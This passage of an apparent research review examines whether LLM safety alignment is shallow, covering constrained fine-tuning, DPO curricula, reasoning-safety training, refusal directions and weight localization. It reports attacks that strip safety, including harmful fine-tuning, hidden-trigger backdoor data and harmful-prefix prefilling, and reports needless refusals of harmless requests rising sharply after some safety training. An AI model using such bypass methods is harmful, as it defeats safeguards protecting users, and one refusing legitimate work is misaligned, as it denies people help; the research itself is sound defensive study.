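$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right],$$

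where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start, the two models are identical and every weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all others. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%. Its weight is 0.89 if it is the thirtieth token of the answer, but only 0.02 if it is the third, so training barely raises the third token's probability any further.

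They also raised the step size gradually over the first ten updates, because at the start the objective does not yet restrain anything. Their main table compares this version with ordinary fine-tuning at a full step size from the beginning. An additional table separates the effect of the gradual start. These are the harmfulness rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, gradual start | Constrained, gradual start |
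|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The row for the hidden trigger gives the rates when the trigger is present. The objective clearly works against deliberately harmful data. For the three harmless datasets, nearly all of the protection comes from the gradual start rather than the constraint. The constraint also limited the improvement in maths accuracy, which rose to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

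Without the gradual start, the constrained model reached 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on the obedient persona, so the method is sensitive to how training begins. The uneven constraint matters too. With $\beta_t$ set to 0.1 everywhere, the harmful examples raised the rate to 86.2%. With $\beta_t$ set to 2 everywhere, the rate stayed at 0.5%, but the model solved only 2.1% of the maths problems after training. Combining the constraint with recovery training did not consistently improve on the constraint alone.

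This kind of constraint can protect a fine-tuning service whose operator chooses the training objective, but it gives no protection once someone has the weights and can train the model however they like.

### A curriculum of preference pairs

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, deepened alignment by changing the order of the preference pairs in DPO training, without any recovery examples. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety behaviour.

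They first cleaned two popular datasets. In one, the preferred response was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, and in the other, the rejected response was safe in 87.2%. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained after cleaning. Some safety training may therefore be weak because many of its examples favor unsafe responses or penalize safe ones.

The researchers ranked the remaining pairs by difficulty by having the starting model answer each request and comparing its answer with the safe and unsafe responses. A pair counts as easy if the model's answer is closer to the safe response. Training then runs in three stages from easy to hard, and each stage also introduces its harder pairs gradually. DPO limits how far a model moves from a reference model, and after each stage the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next.

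Kumar and colleagues measured depth by how much less likely training had made each token $y_t$ of an unsafe response:

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Over 200 responses, average suppression at the later positions (20 to 100) was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged curriculum. But suppression grew at almost every position, including the opening. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens roughly tripled, while the later average rose 2.7-fold, so the later positions' share of the effect did not grow. Moving the reference model probably contributed to the overall increase, because it lets the model change more in total.

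The figure for ordinary DPO is also surprisingly high if safety training barely affects late positions. With natural logarithms, 3.3 means that a typical late token became about 27 times less likely. This fits the idea that DPO trains on late harmful text, unlike reinforcement learning on the model's own refusals.

The curriculum lowered the average harmful response rate on three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average failure rate under five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. When answers began with 20 harmful tokens, the failure rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

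Averages of 9.0 mean that late harmful tokens had become about 8,000 times less likely, but the three models still continued a harmful opening in 15% to 29% of cases. Suppressing the exact words of one response does not prevent a model from giving the same help in different words. The measurement covers only unsafe responses, so it cannot show whether some harmless text also became less likely.

The length of the training responses may also matter. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains models on selected tokens that are meant to be relevant to safety. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses without guidance, most of the selected tokens were line breaks, which the paper attributes to the model's shallow alignment. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, longer responses led to the selection of more tokens with safety-related meanings.

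### Training the reasoning to be safe

Reasoning models can also fail by writing harmful details in their reasoning before refusing in the answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the request while reasoning. They used distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and the full model with 671 billion.

Training starts with 100 harmful prompts and example responses that assess the request, identify and explain the malicious intent, refuse, and suggest something safe instead. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grading model giving four rewards based on whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice.

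To protect other abilities, the model also trains on maths, code and general problems. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from the safety data and $g_r$ the gradient from these problems. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$, which keeps the part that improves safety without affecting reasoning. Reasoning is only approximately unaffected, and only for small steps.

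On a benchmark that judges reasoning and answers separately, the full DeepSeek R1 gave safe answers 94.6% of the time before training, but its reasoning passed only 38.0% of the time. Training raised these figures to 98.8% and 73.0%. For the model with 7 billion weights, the reasoning score rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, while its average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%.

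### Does greater depth cause the robustness?

For answers that begin with harmful text, the link holds almost by definition. A model that stops after 20 harmful tokens must give different next-token probabilities from one that continues, so it needs some change beyond the opening. Recovery training teaches exactly what this test measures, and success on the test is little evidence of resistance to other attacks.

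The results on optimised prompts and varied sampling are more informative, because the recovery examples did not resemble these attacks. Failures fell by at least half on both. Qi and colleagues attribute this to deeper safety alignment, but they did not compare the model with one given the same amount of ordinary refusal training. Lyu and colleagues made that comparison only for attacks that place harmful text in the answer. Some of the improvement on the other attacks could therefore come from stronger refusals at the start of the answer.

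Other results show that a model can become more robust without deeper safety alignment. Constraining the first five tokens protected Llama-2-7B-Chat from most harmful fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues deliberately concentrate their change on a few positions around a written decision to comply or refuse, and do not treat shallowness as a fault. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, suppression rose at both the opening and later positions, so the lower failure rates can't be attributed to either increase alone.

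Bach and colleagues changed the late positions more directly, without any training. At every step they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. When answers were forced to open with four harmful tokens, failures fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The late divergence from the base model rose from about 0.5 to 6.0, and MMLU fell by 1.2 points. The method only amplifies differences between the two models, so the aligned model's later predictions must already have leaned somewhat towards safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also uses safety signals inside the model. But the amplification also affected the first tokens after the forced opening, so the result does not show that the whole answer has to change.

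A model can recover from a harmful answer without having a high average divergence. A model that reliably stops complying at one point in the answer might have a divergence of 5.89 there, as in the earlier example, and almost none at the other 79 positions. Its average over 80 tokens would be only 0.07, but it would be safer than a model with a moderate difference in style throughout.

A better test would train copies of one model with the same number of safety examples and updates, and vary only how far into a harmful answer the refusals begin. If the copies refused equally often at the start of an answer, but those trained on later refusals resisted unrelated attacks better, the depth of the refusals in training would be the likely cause.

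### Needless refusals

A model that has learned to switch to a refusal at any point in an answer might also break off legitimate answers about medicines, crime fiction or computer security. The small drop in AlpacaEval win rate that Qi and colleagues report does not rule this out, because AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions, few of which sound dangerous.

Kumar and colleagues tested their models on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The staged curriculum left needless refusals at 0.3% for Llama-3-8B and zero for Qwen3-8B, and lowered them from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi-1.5-9B. Stronger suppression late in harmful answers therefore need not make a model overcautious.

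SAVeR² caused far more refusals of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model on three sets of such requests. The original model refused 4.7% of them on average, and after safety training without harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, it refused 47.7%. When the training included such examples and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless and answering them, it refused 22.3%, but its average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

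Since all these requests were chosen to look suspicious, the rate in everyday use would be much lower. The trade-off also appears among methods in the same comparison that make no particular attempt at depth. STAR-1 scored 94.3% on safety but refused 35.0% of the harmless requests, while SafeChain scored 59.3% and refused 2.0%. How often a model refuses harmless requests seems to depend at least as much on the harmless examples in its training as on how far into an answer its safety training reaches.

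## Evidence that safety training reaches beyond the opening tokens

When an aligned model continues a harmful answer, its network may have stopped distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, or it may still distinguish them without this affecting the next token. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the models' hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token.

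### A new turn in the middle of an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment*, released in October 2025, tests what happens when, partway through a harmful answer, the software reinserts the template marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens. They then gave each chat model a harmful request and the first part of an answer, up to 2,500 tokens, as if the chat model had written it, and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. The open models, which came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, almost never refused without intervention once the harmful text was long.

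One of the paper's methods pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the marker in a copy of the text and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. The other method applies a simple classifier to the hidden state $h$ at the inserted marker:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability. Harmful and harmless texts are linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ makes $w \cdot h + b$ positive for every harmful text and negative for every harmless one. The researchers trained the classifier on 600,000 hidden states from about 30,000 conversations. In every model family, it was over 99.5% accurate on other conversations. Neither method changes the chat model's weights.

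This table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or the classifier raised an alarm, after 500 tokens of harmful text:

| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Marker inserted, classifier | 100% | 99.7% |
| Model asked whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the marker it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

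On each of seven benchmarks of ordinary questions, the false alarm rate was at most 0.6% when Gemma continued after the marker and at most 1.8% with the classifier. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the rates were 6.2% with the marker and 0.4% with the classifier, compared with 20.6% when the researchers asked the model about its own answer. These rates exclude Gemma's own refusals of 14.0% of the XSTest requests, which an added check would not prevent.

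The classifier may have achieved its near-perfect scores by recognising one model's style, because its harmful training examples came from the same kind of fine-tuned GPT model that wrote the test answers, while the harmless ones came from other sources. But it also worked when Gemma wrote the harmful answers. Four kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded more than half the time against Gemma alone and only 2% of the time with the classifier. The classifier's training also can't explain the refusals after the marker, because that method does not use a classifier.

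The signal also survived further training better than the refusals did. A Gemma model with recovery training initially refused 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but only about 10% of the time after 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca instructions. The classifier still caught over 99% of cases after 1,000 steps.

These results show that a chat model can detect harm late in an answer even when its output doesn't reflect this, but they don't show that it does so while writing normally. Harmful and harmless texts were much harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token of the answer than at the marker. In one example with Gemma, internal features linked to refusal stayed close to zero throughout the harmful text and became active only at the marker. The model may therefore assess harm only when the marker prompts it to.

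The returning refusals are also compatible with shallow safety alignment. After the marker, the model is at the first token of a new turn, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has the largest effect. The user's harmful request is still in the context, so the model may partly be refusing that request again. However, hidden states at the marker became easier to separate as the answer grew longer, which suggests the network also uses the answer's text.

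### Judging harm and refusing

If every layer's hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text. Researchers often find one by subtracting averages:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state for each kind of request. In a two-dimensional example where the average is $(3, 1)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones, the direction is $(2, 0)$. Adding it to the hidden state $(1, 2)$ of a harmless request gives $(3, 2)$, which is closer to the harmful average. If the model then refuses the request, the direction has a causal effect on its behaviour.

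In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Later work cited by *Any-Depth Alignment* found that refusal can also involve several dimensions and partly independent mechanisms. The single direction is still a useful approximation, but it doesn't establish whether the network represents the harmfulness of a request or the need to refuse it.

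In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared hidden states in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at the last token of the user's request and at the last template marker before the answer.

For each request, they measured how similar its hidden state was to the average for harmful requests and to the average for harmless ones, across all $L$ layers:

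$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive score means that the request looks more like a harmful one. The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model went on to answer mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, hidden states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

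The wrongly refused requests, which came from XSTest, often contain dangerous-sounding words, so the first signal is probably not just a response to such words.

To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, telling it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reversed the usual pattern, in which models accept harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Without this question, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on refusals in the other two models.

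The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of those requests hardly changed. The researchers' measure of refusal inside the model also changed little, so the experiment doesn't show which later step the fine-tuning affected. It does show that a model can lose its safe behaviour while keeping the internal signal of harm, much as in the fine-tuning test in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

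### Signals in base models

The models in both studies had already gone through safety training. If base models carry the same signals, post-training may mainly connect these existing representations to refusal. Chen and colleagues made base models refuse by changing only the output layer, which is some evidence for this.

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared base and chat versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. (They are a different group from the LIMA team.) They trained simple classifiers at each layer to tell harmful requests from normal ones. After the first few layers, the classifiers were over 95% accurate, and they did about as well on base models as on chat models.

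The chat and base models differed in their middle layers. Zhou and colleagues applied the output layer to the hidden states there to see which words each model would have predicted if it had stopped at that point. In the chat models, harmful requests led to words that express negative emotions or often begin a refusal, and normal requests led to positive words. The base version of Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern and often predicted words such as "answer" for both kinds of request. The researchers conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that alignment links these concepts to refusals.

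Their evidence for the link is better than their evidence for the concepts. The harmful requests came from existing safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could have told them apart by topic or style. The researchers point out that it performed close to chance before the first layer, but that test used only the last token of the request, which at this stage contains no information about the earlier words. The classifier could still be recognising suspicious words once the network has combined them. Testing base models on XSTest requests would be a better check.

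*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined truthfulness as well as refusal. It compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's fully post-trained version and another developer's instruction-tuned version. A classifier trained to recognise true statements from the base model's hidden states was then tested on both post-trained models. On all six sets of statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the post-trained model itself. The representation of truth therefore seems to come from pretraining and to survive post-training largely unchanged.

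The results for refusal were different. The base model's refusal direction had little similarity to the directions in the post-trained models. This table shows how often each model refused 100 harmless requests after the researchers added a refusal direction to its hidden states:

| Direction added | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Fully post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
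| From the instruction-tuned model | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| From the fully post-trained model | not reported | not reported | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The 85% result is a substantial exception, since the base model's direction worked well in the instruction-tuned model. They also chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction. If these differed between models, that alone could make the directions look dissimilar.

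The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% or 99% for the post-trained models. Kissane and colleagues had earlier found refusals in base models too, and had shown that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. Base models therefore have some of the mechanism for refusing, as the experiments with refusal prefixes suggested, though part of it may come from chatbot answers in their pretraining text.

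Together, these studies make it likely that base models can already recognise harmful requests, at least blunt ones, and that post-training makes models much more reliable at refusing the requests they recognise as harmful. The studies support the elicitation view better for recognising harm than for refusing, because part of the refusal mechanism seems to be new or substantially changed.

### Small sets of neurons and weights

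In 2024, Li and Kim proposed a "superficial safety alignment hypothesis", which holds that a small number of components is enough to establish a model's safety behaviour. They sorted the network's units into those that mattered only for safety, only for usefulness, for both or for neither. When they froze the safety-critical components, 7.5% of the total, a model kept its safety behaviour while fine-tuning adapted it to new tasks. They also found that using redundant units, 20% of a pretrained model, for alignment caused little loss of other abilities.

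Although 7.5% is a small share of the units, it amounts to 525 million weights in a model with 7 billion, if the units are of equal size. Freezing these units also shows only that they help preserve safety, since they still depend on the rest of the network for their input.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a similar concentration in preference tuning. The researchers replaced the activations of selected neurons in an instruction-tuned model with those from a version also trained with DPO. Replacing about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, recovered over 90% of DPO's safety performance. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not. But the inserted activations come from the complete DPO model, whose other neurons helped to compute them. The selected neurons may therefore pass on the result of a computation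 spread across much more of the network.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights a model needs to write harmful answers, rather than those it needs to refuse. They scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives a harmful answer a low probability. If a weight is 2 and the derivative is −0.3, the score is −0.6. Setting the weight to zero would then raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

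Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers. The modified models often went back to refusing even after an answer had begun with harmful text. When the researchers also prevented refusals, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. Most other abilities declined little, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. The weights identified using malware requests also affected answers involving hate speech and physical harm.

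This separation was much clearer in aligned models than in base models, where reducing harmful answers cut general ability more. Across successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, the separation grew gradually during post-training, especially after preference tuning. After pretraining and instruction tuning, most of the separation depended on refusals. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment concentrates the production of harmful answers in a smaller, more separable set of weights.

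This is the strongest evidence here that safety training changes how a model produces harmful text, as well as how it begins an answer. Such a change could leave the next-token distributions late in a harmful answer almost the same, so the evidence does not contradict the measurements by Qi and colleagues, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that safety training changes only the refusal. However, Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled experiment to separate the effect of safety training from that of further training in general. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also largely restored the models' ability to write harmful answers, so the removed weights did not contain the underlying knowledge.

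### Position, parameters and representation

Qi and colleagues note that safety may be shallow or deep in ways other than token position. Training can change mainly the first few output tokens, make only a small change to the parameters, or make a change that has a simple internal representation, and none of these implies another.

A model uses the same weights at every token, so changing a few of them can affect a whole answer, as with the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed. Developers can also update every weight and still change the model's answers mainly in the opening tokens. Counting changed weights therefore cannot show where in an answer safety training acts, nor can per-token KL divergence show how many weights the training changed.

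A simple representation can also result from a complicated computation. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. A network might evaluate requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm differently, then combine the results into one refusal signal. A researcher who examined only that signal would find a single direction and could easily conclude that safety as a whole is just as simple.

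*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the idea that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its representations as a hypothesis, not a settled explanation. Whether it holds depends on the model and the intervention. This caution seems right for the experiments here, which used a limited set of models and different methods to locate "safety". Even if refusal depends on a small mechanism in all of these models, safety as a whole need not be a filter added to an otherwise unchanged base model.

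Refusing is one part of safe behaviour. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow field makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Many of these questions are harmless, so refusing them would not solve the problem. Most of the evidence on refusal comes from blunt requests in AdvBench and similar collections. It has little bearing on how a model learns to give careful medical advice or answer the harmless part of a mixed request, which may require much larger changes than refusal does.
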